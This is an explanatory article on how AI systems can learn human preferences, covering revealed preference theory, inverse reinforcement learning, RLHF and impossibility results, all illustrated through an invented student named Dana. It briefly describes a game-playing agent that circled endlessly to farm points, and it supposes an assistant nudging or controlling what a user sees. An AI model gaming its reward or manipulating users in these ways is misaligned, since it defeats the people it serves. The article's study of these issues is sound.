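# Revealed preferences and preference elicitation interfaces: how AI systems can learn what people want

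## Preferences, choices and the problem of learning what people want

A preference is a comparison between options. For example, a person who prefers tea to coffee would rather have tea when both are on offer. Preference elicitation means learning people's preferences by watching what they choose, asking them, or giving them tools that help them work out and express what they want. Economists and psychologists have studied it for decades. It is now also a central problem in artificial intelligence, because engineers cannot write down in advance everything a person would want an AI system to do or avoid. The system has to learn much of this from the person, and researchers call building systems that can do this value learning.

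Suppose a student named Dana says, and believes, that she wants to be asleep by eleven, but she plays an online game until two on five nights out of seven. She asks an AI assistant to manage her evenings and lets it dim the lights, mute her friends' messages and close the game. It is not obvious what the assistant should try to achieve.

Dana is invented, but her habit is common. Kroese, De Ridder and colleagues (2014) named it in *Bedtime procrastination* and defined it as going to bed later than intended when nothing external prevents an earlier night. Suh (2026), in *Why we postpone sleep*, discusses a study that followed college students with daily diaries and motion sensors. The students went to bed later than they had intended on 54% of nights. Their most common reason was losing track of time (32.6%), followed by wanting time to themselves (20%). Suh also describes people with insomnia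 who stay up on purpose until they feel sleepy enough to fall asleep. An assistant with access only to the time and the game's log cannot tell whether someone playing at two in the morning has lost track of time, has decided that the time to themselves is worth the lost sleep, or is waiting to feel sleepy.

### Revealed, stated and reflective preferences

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses when other options were available. Dana played at midnight when she could have gone to bed, so her revealed preference at that time was for the game. Paul Samuelson and other economists developed the idea from the 1930s onward, and it works well for many everyday choices. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, where there is little reason to doubt that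 she likes chocolate better.

A stated preference is one that a person reports in words, ratings or instructions. Dana's stated preference is to be asleep by eleven. Such reports can also be inaccurate. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as the most important influence on whether they wanted an AI's help, but it had almost no bearing on what they chose.

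A reflective preference is what a person would want with better information and more careful thought. Dana's might match her statement, or it might be something she has neither said nor done, such as two late nights a week with her friends and early nights otherwise. In *Compass*, a study of short-video feeds, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) treat reflective preferences as ones that people form through continuing reflection on their goals and values, and so often cannot state on demand. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, discusses a similar idea, the informed preference, which is what a person would want if they were rational and informed. Even an informed preference may not match what is good for the person because, as Gabriel points out, someone can be fully informed, reason well about means, and still have an end that harms them.

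These differences matter because Dana's assistant would act differently depending on which kind of preference it targeted. An assistant that targets her revealed preference should have the game loaded by ten, while one that targets her stated preference should close it at eleven, even in the middle of a match. Her reflective preference may be the most attractive target, but nobody can read it directly from a log or a transcript. Gabriel notes that a designer who aims at informed preferences has to apply some corrective filter to the preferences people display, and that filter does not come from the data.

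Dana's choices may even conflict with one another. Beshears and colleagues give an example about an investment that can be adapted to her evening. Suppose that if Dana stops the game, she loses 4 units of enjoyment tonight and gains 6 units of benefit tomorrow, and that she counts everything that is not happening right now at half its value. At breakfast both the loss and the benefit lie ahead, so stopping looks worth ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1, and she sets a limit on the game. At eleven the loss is immediate and counts in full, so stopping looks worth ½ × 6 − 4 = −1, and she lifts the limit. She could have chosen otherwise both times, yet her choices reveal opposite preferences about the same evening. Beshears and colleagues conclude that revealed preferences cannot be a reliable guide in such a case without a further assumption about which choice deserves the weight.

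### Reward functions, policies and two ways of learning

Researchers turn preferences into numbers so that they can compute with them. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Mathematicians have proved that such a function exists for any ranking of outcomes that obeys certain axioms of rationality, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains.

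A reward function plays a similar role in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much total reward as it can. It assigns each outcome or action a number for how good it is, and is the usual formal stand-in for what a person wants. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation, such as "Stop at eleven before a morning class, otherwise play until tired." The reward function "An hour of sleep before a class is worth 3, an hour of play is worth 2, any other hour of sleep is worth 1" partly explains why someone would follow that policy.

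Writing a good reward function by hand is hard. Gabriel describes an agent that learned to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. It circled endlessly, scoring well but never finishing the race. Failures like this are a large part of why researchers want systems to learn the reward function from people.

Inverse reinforcement learning does this by searching for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the algorithm searches for a policy. One common form of the inverse method begins with a set of candidate reward functions and a prior probability for each. The algorithm works out how likely the observed behaviour would be under each candidate, then shifts probability towards the candidates that fit best. Given Dana's week, candidates that rank play above sleep become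 more probable.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people's judgements of a system's behaviour. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) set the pattern by having a human overseer compare short segments of an agent's behaviour and using the comparisons in place of a reward signal from the environment. For a language model, people first read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers then train a reward model to score answers in a way that agrees with those judgements as closely as possible. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The people marking the answers seldom have to live with the ones they pick, so their task is rather different from Dana's choice at midnight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class direct comparisons of this kind as stated preferences.

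### The Boltzmann model of choice

Both methods need a rule that connects what a person wants to what the person does. If the rule were that people always choose the best option, one careless click would rule out the truth. The standard remedy is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, though not always. In symbols, the probability of choosing option *a* is proportional to an exponential of its utility:

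$$P(a) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, U(a)\big)$$

Here *U(a)* is the utility of *a*, or its expected utility when the outcome is uncertain. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that they pick the best option approaches 1.

Suppose that playing is worth 2 to Dana and sleeping is worth 1. With β = 1, the probability that she plays is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. With β = 3 it rises to about 95%, and with β = 0 it is 50%. A learning system has to work backwards, inferring the utilities from her choices. Dana played on five nights out of seven. If the system assumes β = 1, the best-fitting utility of playing is about 0.92 higher than that of sleeping. If it assumes β = 3, the gap shrinks to about 0.31. No positive value of β makes the best-fitting utility of sleeping the higher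 one, because the formula treats mistakes as occasional departures from a person's usual choice, and Dana usually makes the choice she says she regrets.

For choices between two options, the formula depends only on the difference between their utilities. Statisticians call this case the Bradley–Terry model, and RLHF generally uses it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that some researchers add a fixed error rate, assuming that a person follows the formula 90% of the time and otherwise answers at random. This version still treats people's errors as random noise.

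Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give the model a principled defence in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, deriving it as the distribution that assumes the least about a person except that, on average, their choices come within some margin of the best available. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways, for instance by giving a loss more weight than an equal gain, and that no amount of random noise reproduces this. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) accept part of the objection but keep the formula. Engineers typically use a single value of β for every annotator and every comparison. Horter and colleagues instead have a language model estimate how likely each judgement is to reflect a cognitive bias, and they lower β for the suspect ones so that they count for less in training.

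### What feedback means

The Boltzmann formula is one way to describe how what people do relates to what they want. A system cannot learn from feedback without some account of this relationship, whether the designer assumes it or the system learns it. This holds even for a reward function written by hand. The boat goes round in circles if the system treats "maximise the score" as a complete statement of what the designer wants in every situation. A system that treats the instruction as good evidence only for the situations the designer had in mind has a reason to check before doing something strange.

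Jeon and colleagues break the assumed meaning into two parts. One is the set of options the person was choosing from, which may be shown or only implied. The other, which they call a grounding, translates each option into behaviour by the robot or AI system so that the reward function can score it. Their scheme covers acts that hardly look like choices.

| What the person does | Options the system assumes | What the system infers |
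|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two behaviours | The two on display | The chosen behaviour is at least as good as the other |
| Demonstrates a task | Every way of doing the task | The demonstration is at least as good as any alternative |
| Pushes a moving robot aside | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent to fit this push, beats the paths that other pushes would have produced |
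| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | Stopping at that moment beats carrying on |
| Gives an instruction in words | Every instruction the person could have given | Behaviour that fits this instruction is better on average than behaviour that fits another |

Much can go wrong in the middle column. If Dana dismisses the assistant's reminder at eleven, what the assistant can learn depends on the options she had. If she could either dismiss it or go to bed, her choice reveals something about sleep. But if she was in the middle of a match that she couldn't leave without letting down her team, it reveals only that the reminder came at a bad time. Jeon and colleagues warn that the system never observes an implied set of options, and that a wrong guess about the set can make the inference worse. Some of the burden also falls on people, because when a system assumes that demonstrations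 are good, a demonstration is useful to it only if the person takes the trouble to give a good one.

### Elicitation interfaces

A designer who controls what appears on the screen can remove some of this guesswork. An elicitation interface is any means a system uses to learn a person's preferences by presenting options or questions and recording the response. A very simple one shows two chatbot answers with a button under each. Others ask a clarifying question, offer a slider, or show a gallery of alternatives.

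In more elaborate interfaces, an AI system generates controls to suit the task. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher who wants to gather comments that co-authors have left in several places. The system asks which comments to include, then shows a rough sketch with some alternative layouts. The researcher replaces a stacked list with a board with columns, and the finished page still has small marks where the researcher can ask for a different form.

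Before building this, Kim and colleagues showed ten people some ready-made interfaces and asked what they would change. The participants made 332 requests. Several said that a polished, finished look had kept them from considering changes at all, so a designer would have been wrong to take their silence for satisfaction. Some of the requests may have reflected constructed preferences, which people form while answering a question, rather than preferences they already had.

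An interface can also combine behaviour and statements. Barua and colleagues' system, Compass, is a browser extension for YouTube's short videos. In their example, a user watches several clips of video games, then realises that they have drawn her in and dislikes one. The extension then offers her a rule to avoid such videos, which she can accept or ignore. Dana's assistant could similarly offer her a choice after a third late night, between a hard stop at eleven and a warning before the last match that would end by then. The warning may be all she needs if she mostly loses track of time. If she wants the hours for herself, she may well turn down both, and the assistant will have learned something it could not get from the game's log.

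Two questions remain about an assistant like Dana's. The first is how much her choices can show about what she wants, however many the assistant records, when a slip can look the same from outside as a deliberate trade-off. The second is what the assistant has an incentive to do. An AI system that is meant to serve Dana, but is unsure what she wants, might do best by helping her express herself more clearly, or it might do better by guessing, controlling what she sees, or nudging her towards wants that are easier to satisfy. Researchers study these incentives with assistance games, models in which a human and an AI share one reward function that only the human knows.

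## What the choices of a consistent person reveal

Dana is hard to learn from because she sets a limit on her game at breakfast and lifts it at eleven. Economists started with an easier case, a shopper whose tastes stay fixed and who never makes mistakes, and worked out exactly what an observer can learn from that shopper's choices. Anything those choices don't reveal will also stay hidden from a system that can correct for people's mistakes.

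### From Samuelson's axiom to Afriat's theorem

In 1938 Samuelson set out to remove utility from economics, because most economists thought nobody could measure it. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes his plan to derive the standard predictions about demand from conditions on observable choices alone. Samuelson's condition became known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under it, a person who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another never buys the second when they could have afforded the first.

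Suppose a shopper buys rice and lentils. In the first week, rice costs 1 per kilo and lentils cost 2, and the shopper buys 2 kilos of rice and 4 of lentils, written (2, 4). In the second week, the prices swap and the shopper buys (4, 2).

| Prices of rice and lentils | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | Shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 10 | 8 | (2, 4) |
| (2, 1) | 8 | 10 | (4, 2) |

Each week the shopper spent 10 on one bundle when the other would have cost 8. Buying the cheaper bundle would have left 2 to spend on more of both goods. So if the shopper always prefers more of both, the first week's purchase implies that (2, 4) ranks above (4, 2), and the second week's implies the reverse. The choices violate the weak axiom, and no fixed ranking that favors more of both goods can explain them.

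Contradictions can also hide in chains. A second shopper buys a kilo of rice for 2 when lentils cost 1 and beans cost 3. Later this shopper buys lentils for 2 when beans cost 1 and rice costs 3, and later still buys beans for 2 when rice costs 1 and lentils cost 3. No two of these purchases conflict, yet together they put rice above lentils, lentils above beans and beans above rice. Hendrik Houthakker extended Samuelson's condition to chains in 1950. Sydney Afriat gave a version for finite sets of purchases in 1967, and Hal Varian later named it the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Write *x R y* if the person bought *x* when *y* cost no more, and *x P y* if *y* cost strictly less. GARP forbids any sequence of purchases in which

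$$x_1 \, R \, x_2 \, R \, \dots \, R \, x_K \quad \text{and} \quad x_K \, P \, x_1$$

Anyone who maximises a utility function, and always wants a little more of something, satisfies GARP. Afriat proved the converse. If a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some such utility function explains all of them, meaning that every chosen bundle has at least as much utility as anything else the person could have afforded. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) describes GARP as the only consequence that utility maximisation has for such data.

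The proof goes through a set of inequalities that a computer can check quickly. Give each purchase *t* a number *u*ₜ for how good it was and a positive number *λ*ₜ for how much an extra unit of money was worth at the time. Then require, for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*,

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

where *p*ₜ lists the prices and the last term is the extra money that bundle *s* would have cost at those prices. In words, *s* can be better than *t* only by as much as that extra money was worth. For the first shopper, (4, 2) would have cost 2 less in the first week, so *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − 2*λ*₁. The second week gives *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 2*λ*₂. Adding the two yields 0 ≤ −2(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂), which is impossible for positive *λ*s. When the inequalities do have a solution, Afriat's recipe turns it into a utility function:

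$$U(x) = \min_t \big[\, u_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x - x_t) \,\big]$$

This function is always concave, which roughly means that it has diminishing returns. So adding diminishing returns to the theory adds nothing that purchases of this kind could refute. But the result depends on people being able to buy goods in any quantity. Dziewulski and colleagues note that when all goods come in whole units, a perfect utility maximiser may violate GARP. Many of the choices an AI system observes involve only whole units.

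### The efficiency index

Real people often fail the test somewhere, so in 1973 Afriat proposed a measure of how badly they fail, the critical cost efficiency index. A bundle now counts as rejected only if it would have cost at most *e* times what the person spent, where *e* is a number between 0 and 1. At *e* = 1 this is the original test. As *e* falls, fewer comparisons count and contradictions disappear. The index is the largest *e* at which the choices pass. The first shopper turned down bundles costing 8 while spending 10, so the contradiction disappears when *e* reaches 0.8, which is that shopper's index. The second shopper's index is 0.5.

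Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, give the exact meaning of 0.8 in two parts, both of which can be checked on the rice and lentils. First, whatever well-behaved utility function one attributes to the shopper, in at least one week they could have done just as well while spending about 20% less. Any such function ranks one bundle at least as high as the other, and in the week when the shopper bought the one that does not rank higher, the other would have cost 8. Second, under some utility function, the overspending is never worse than that. One such function multiplies the kilos of rice by the kilos of lentils. Both bundles score 8, and the cheapest way to score 8 at either week's prices costs 8. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, counted at least 70 empirical papers that use the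 index, and most of those reviewed instead read 0.8 as 20% of the money wasted.

Part of Echenique's complaint is that "waste" suggests a single sum of money that the shopper could have kept. In one of the note's examples, two purchases cost 1 each and the index is 0.8. Buying each bundle at the other's prices would have cost 1.3 in total instead of 2, a saving of 35%. Polisson and Quah see no difficulty in interpreting the index once it is described in their careful wording, which Echenique also recommends.

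A second complaint is that the index measures how costly the contradictions are, not how often they occur, and this matters more for anyone who wants to learn from the choices. Echenique imagines Alice and Bob, who each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice follows the same one in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates, yet both score 0.8. A learner could reasonably treat Alice's odd purchase as a slip and recover her usual preference, but Bob doesn't have one.

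A high score also doesn't mean that a person's or an AI system's goals are good. Economists have begun to run these tests on language models. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets to allocate in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average index was above 0.997, higher than that of human subjects in similar experiments, though each task had only two goods and fairly few budgets. Andrews proposes using such tests to evaluate and train models because the tests need no human labels, but stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

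### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose the shopper had bought the bundles the other way round, (4, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 4) at prices (2, 1). Each purchase then costs 8 and the other bundle would have cost 10, which is more than the shopper spent. The index is 1. Even so, an observer cannot say which bundle this shopper likes better. Afriat's recipe, with both *λ*s set to 1, *r* for kilos of rice and *l* for kilos of lentils, gives

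$$U(r, l) = \min(u_1 + r + 2l - 8,\; u_2 + 2r + l - 8)$$

and any *u*₁ and *u*₂ that differ by at most 2 will fit. If they are equal, the shopper is indifferent between the bundles. If *u*₂ is larger the shopper prefers (2, 4), and if *u*₁ is larger, (4, 2). All of these functions explain the purchases perfectly.

Watching the shopper make more purchases might not reveal which bundle they prefer. At prices (1, 1), a shopper with 6 to spend could afford either bundle, but might well buy 3 kilos of each good instead, which would leave the preference unknown. Asking the shopper to choose between just the two bundles would reveal it at once. This is one reason to design the menu instead of waiting for the right prices.

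Some preferences concern outcomes that people never get to choose between. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) gives the example of voting. People care who wins an election, but no individual voter chooses the winner. Their past votes help predict how they will vote between two new candidates only if those votes are evidence of which policies and personalities they favour.

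To predict choices from menus that nobody has faced, economists assume a family of utility functions and fit it to the choices they have, as Beck describes. The quality of the predictions then depends on the family as well as on the data. An AI system that learns a reward function and acts on it in a new situation relies on the same kind of assumption.

### The same gaps in inverse reinforcement learning

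Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They argue that the field, mostly without considering alternatives, adopted revealed preference theory's assumption that one can infer people's values from their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is closer to the economists' method than RLHF is, with policies in place of bundles of goods and the rules of the environment in place of prices.

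Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a constant utility function fits any purchases, which is why Afriat's theorem has to assume that people always want a little more of something. Similarly, a reward function that is 0 everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. If nothing matters to Dana, playing until two is as good as any other evening, so her policy is optimal. An algorithm that looks only for a reward function that makes her behaviour optimal can't rule this one out.

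The Boltzmann model helps because it predicts that Dana would pick at random if her reward were constant, and so would play on about half her nights. Her record of five nights in seven is only about 1.9 times as probable under the best-fitting reward function as under the constant one, but ten weeks like it would raise the ratio to about 770. Given the model, her inconsistency is even useful, because the frequency of her slips indicates how far apart the options are, while a person who never slips reveals only their order. The learner still cannot separate the size of the gap from β, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities the same.

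Other ambiguities survive any amount of data. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described an important one, potential shaping, in 1999. Give every state *s* of the world an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), its potential. Then change the reward for moving from state *s* to the next state *s′* like this:

$$R'(s, s') = R(s, s') + \gamma \, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward that arrives one step later. Over a sequence of steps, the bonus for entering each state cancels the penalty for leaving it. Only −Φ(*s*₀), the penalty for leaving the starting state, remains. It is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

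The alternatives can be strange. For example, suppose that γ = 1 over one of Dana's days, and that being in bed has a potential of 5 and everything else has a potential of 0. The new reward function adds 5 when she gets into bed and subtracts 5 when she gets out. It describes someone who loves going to bed and hates getting up, which may be quite wrong about Dana, but it predicts exactly the same behaviour. The result also holds for Boltzmann choosers who weigh the long-run value of each action, because shaping changes the values of all the actions available in a given state by the same amount.

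Potential shaping is usually harmless for an assistant that will act on what it has learned. The potentials cancel whatever effects actions have, so an assistant with the wrong potentials would still make the right plans, even in a new flat with new devices. Problems arise if the assistant stops counting rewards too early. If it counted them only until midnight, it would add the 5 for getting Dana into bed but never subtract the 5 for getting her out, so it would have a reason to push her into bed that she does not share.

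Ambiguity is more dangerous when it involves things that have always occurred together. Suppose Dana has always fallen asleep soon after closing her laptop at night. A candidate reward function that values sleep and one that values a closed laptop explain her past behavior equally well, and an assistant that could only remind her of the time would act the same way under either. But if the assistant could close the game and lock the laptop itself, it would succeed under the reward function that values a closed laptop even if Dana were lying awake with her phone.

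A choice also doesn't show how a person ranks the options they rejected. If a commuter always takes the train, a learner that assumes perfect choices can infer that the commuter likes the train best, but not whether they prefer the bus to a taxi. This gap matters only when the train is unavailable, such as during a strike.

In each case, the assistant needs to know which reward function is right only if the ones that fit the person's choices so far would lead to different actions in the new setting. When they do, more weeks of the same behaviour will not show which is right, so the assistant has to ask the person or observe them in a setting where the reward functions predict different choices.

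### Belief and desire

A woman comes in from a run and drinks from a glass of clear liquid. She thinks it is water, but it is white vinegar that her flatmate left out for cleaning. She has in fact chosen vinegar over water from the tap beside her, but an observer who infers that she likes vinegar will mispredict both her reaction and her next choice. Tasting the vinegar changes her beliefs about what is in the glass, but not what she wants. Beck discusses a similar case, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado cream.

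Hausman has pressed this point for more than two decades. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argued that economists should abandon revealed preference. The later paper uses an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, in which Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes that it is closed. They make the same choice despite opposite preferences, and Hausman concludes that without information about beliefs, we can't infer preferences from choices or choices from preferences.

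What a choice reveals about someone's preferences can depend heavily on their beliefs. Suppose a doctor diagnoses an illness whenever the expected harm of missing it exceeds the expected harm of a false alarm. If the doctor thinks the patient has a 50% chance of being ill, the diagnosis shows only that a miss is at least as bad as a false alarm. If the doctor puts the chance at 10%, the same diagnosis shows that a miss is at least nine times as bad, since 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9.

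Watching many bets does not always remove the ambiguity. Andrews describes a test by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito for whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility function could explain someone's investments. In its basic form, the test assumes that money is equally useful whatever happens. Without that assumption, the ambiguity returns. Someone who pays a high price for a ticket that pays out only if it rains may think rain is likely, or may need the money more on wet days.

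### What defenders of revealed preference claim

Part of the disagreement is about what "preference" means. Amartya Sen observed in 1977 that the word can mean what makes a person better off, but can also, fairly naturally, be defined as what they choose. These meanings differ whenever someone acts from duty against their own interests. Hausman thinks that economists use neither meaning. A voter can prefer that one party win the Senate even if she is sure the result won't affect her own interests. For Hausman, a preference is a ranking of alternatives by everything that matters to the person, and together with beliefs and constraints it determines what they do.

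Such a ranking is still not a reflective preference. Hausman says explicitly that it may rest on whim and may change when the person thinks more carefully. When Dana lifts her limit at eleven, her ranking at that moment reflects her urge to keep playing.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) takes the other side. Thoma concedes that economists must know something about what people believe, but includes those beliefs in the description of the options. On this account, Tony chose Bella Napoli from a menu that, as he saw it, did not include Vesuvio, so he never turned Vesuvio down. Preferences can then still be patterns in what people do or would choose, and the theory needs only what Thoma calls "a limited mentalism". Economists can treat the psychology behind the choices as a black box, which keeps the theory general.

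Another objection is that a pattern in someone's choices cannot explain those choices. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that the objection relies on a view of explanation that defenders of revealed preferences should reject, and offers them one based on unification. Guala takes a middle position, that preferences are dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs and may have different causes in different agents. Guala's account leads Hausman to accept that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in some sense.

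The critics' best reply to Thoma concerns evidence. Hausman says that if Tony and Vincent chose from different menus, nobody can observe what they chose just by watching them. And if preference covers what people would choose as well as what they do choose, it becomes a prediction about how they would act if they believed they had certain options. Beck adds that the benefits of the black box are not special to Thoma's view, because one can also define preferences as mental states by the role they play, without saying how the brain realises them.

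Thoma's side has a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it defends only a modest thesis about what "preference" means in economists' models. As Beck points out, someone who holds this thesis can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and be referring to something in her mind. The thesis doesn't imply that choices show what is good for people or what they would want on reflection, and it doesn't let an observer ignore beliefs. Whether Hausman or Thoma is right, an assistant that sees Dana dismiss its reminder needs to know if she thought she was putting it off for ten minutes or switching it off for good.

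### Eliciting beliefs separately

One way forward is to ask about beliefs directly and use choices only to infer preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried this on language models, with four stylised problems in medical diagnosis. They showed a model a patient's details and asked for the probability that the patient had a given condition. Separately, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then used a version of the Boltzmann formula to estimate how heavily the model's choices penalised a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. The formula fixes only the ratios between these penalties, because it cannot separate utility from β.

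The models were DeepSeek-R1, Llama-4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort. When Yamin and colleagues combined the estimated costs with each model's stated probabilities, the resulting predictions matched between 61% and 82% of its decisions. The costs the models reported when asked matched only 24% to 60%. The estimates were not very sensitive to errors in the stated probabilities. Random noise that shifted them by about 10% changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5%.

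However, information meant to affect only the models' beliefs also changed what they appeared to want. When the prompt included a probability, the models became more decisive, and the estimated penalty they placed on deferring rose relative to the one they placed on a false alarm. This happened even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate.

Asking people about their beliefs raises a further difficulty, because what they say is itself a choice. Hausman notes that we can infer what Amy believes from what she says only if we assume that she aims to tell the truth. If the assistant asks Dana at eleven how tired she will be tomorrow and she says "not very", she may believe it, or she may just want to keep playing.

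## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

Dana's assistant can't assume that she chooses well, as an observer of a consistent shopper can. She may play until two because the game is worth the lost sleep, or because she can't resist it. The assistant has to infer both what she wants and how she goes wrong from the same evenings. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the assistant can't determine both just by watching her, no matter how long it watches.

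### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward function

Mindermann and Armstrong's proof describes a person in two parts. The reward function is what the person wants. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. A planner and a reward function are compatible with Dana if together they produce the policy she follows. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Mindermann and Armstrong assume that it already knows this policy completely, including what she would do in situations that never arise.

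Suppose Dana's friends are online five nights a week. She plays until 2 a.m. on those nights and goes to bed at 11 p.m. on the other two. Most people would accept an explanation that uses the numbers from her conflicting choices: an early night is worth 6 to her the next day, playing with her friends is worth 4, and her planner counts tomorrow at half its value. When her friends are online, stopping looks worth ½ × 6 − 4 = −1, so she plays. When they are offline, playing is worth only 2 and stopping looks worth ½ × 6 − 2 = 1, so she stops. On this account all five late nights are mistakes, since an early night is really worth 2 more to her than playing with her friends.

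But she might also be perfectly rational. Her reward could be 1 for playing when her friends are online and for sleeping when they are not, and 0 for everything else. A planner that always picks the highest reward would then produce the same week. So would a planner that always picks the lowest reward, if those same actions had a reward of −1. If the reward were 0 everywhere, a planner that returns Dana's policy whatever the reward would also produce that week. Negating every reward in the sensible explanation also leaves her behaviour unchanged if the planner reverses the signs before doing anything else.

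| What Dana wants | How she chooses | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| Early nights more than the game | Counts tomorrow at half its value | Bed at eleven every night |
| Exactly what she does | Always picks the best option | The game on five nights, bed on two |
| The opposite of what she does | Always picks the worst option | Bed on five nights, the game on two |
| Nothing | Follows the same routine whatever she wants | It makes no difference |
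| Late nights, because she dislikes sleep even more than the game | Takes good for bad, then counts tomorrow at half its value | The game every night |

All five rows predict every one of Dana's evenings equally well. We could add rows forever, because the first theorem shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. A planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy is enough to prove this. It fits Dana's evenings whether she longs for early nights or cares only about collecting stamps.

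If a person chooses consistently, observing her in a new setting often resolves ambiguity about what she wants. It doesn't separate her wants from her mistakes, because the planner, the assumed process that turns her wants into actions, can also account for whatever she does there.

Mindermann and Armstrong measure how badly an assistant could do by guessing as regret, the gap between the best total reward available and what the assistant's plan achieves. An earlier version of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann's *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018), gives the full proof that, in the worst case, even the most cautious plan only halves the largest possible regret. The proof starts from the reward function for which the best and worst plans are furthest apart. Suppose the best scores 10 and the worst −10, so the largest possible regret is 20. A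 plan that scores 4 falls 6 short. But Dana's behaviour cannot rule out the opposite reward function, under which that plan scores −4 and falls 14 short. No plan can fall less than 10 short under both. An assistant with some idea of which reward functions are likely could expect to do far better, but it would have to get that idea from somewhere other than Dana's behaviour.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

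The hypothesis that Dana always picks the worst option is silly. Scientists usually discard silly hypotheses that fit the data by preferring simpler ones, but the second theorem shows that this does not work here.

Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of something. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function produces Dana's policy, so no compatible pair can take much less code than the policy. The silly pairs take hardly any more. The Dana who wants nothing requires only a reward of zero and a line that returns the policy whatever the reward. The perfectly rational Dana requires a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and a short loop that finds the highest number. The Dana who always picks the worst option requires the same code with two minus signs added. All three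 pairs are therefore within a small constant of the length of the shortest compatible pair.

Reversing a sensible explanation also takes only two minus signs, so favouring simpler explanations cannot reliably distinguish a Dana who wants early nights from one who wants to avoid them.

Mindermann and Armstrong go further and argue that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods changed when they thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and within one person depending on the order of the questions. This claim about complexity is a conjecture, but the main result doesn't depend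 on it. The silly pairs are already close to the minimum complexity, so even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, it would be simpler by only a small constant.

The theorem assumes a "reasonable" programming language, one in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. In a contrived language, the single character 0 could stand for the sensible explanation, which would then easily be the simplest. Even a "small" difference in complexity can matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit of code. A difference of 20 bits makes one explanation about a million times as probable as another, but nothing in the theorem suggests that the difference would favour the sensible explanation. The theorem also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which engineers do not use. Rohin Shah, in a note introducing Armstrong's plain-language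 account of the result, says that the proof does not clearly extend to the complexity penalties used in machine learning, though Shah thinks it suggests that they would fail too.

### Unlimited data and the wrong model of the person

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines a table that lists what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and a computer with unlimited speed and memory. The task is to use these to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem, because real systems have far less to work with, but he argues that it is still hard.

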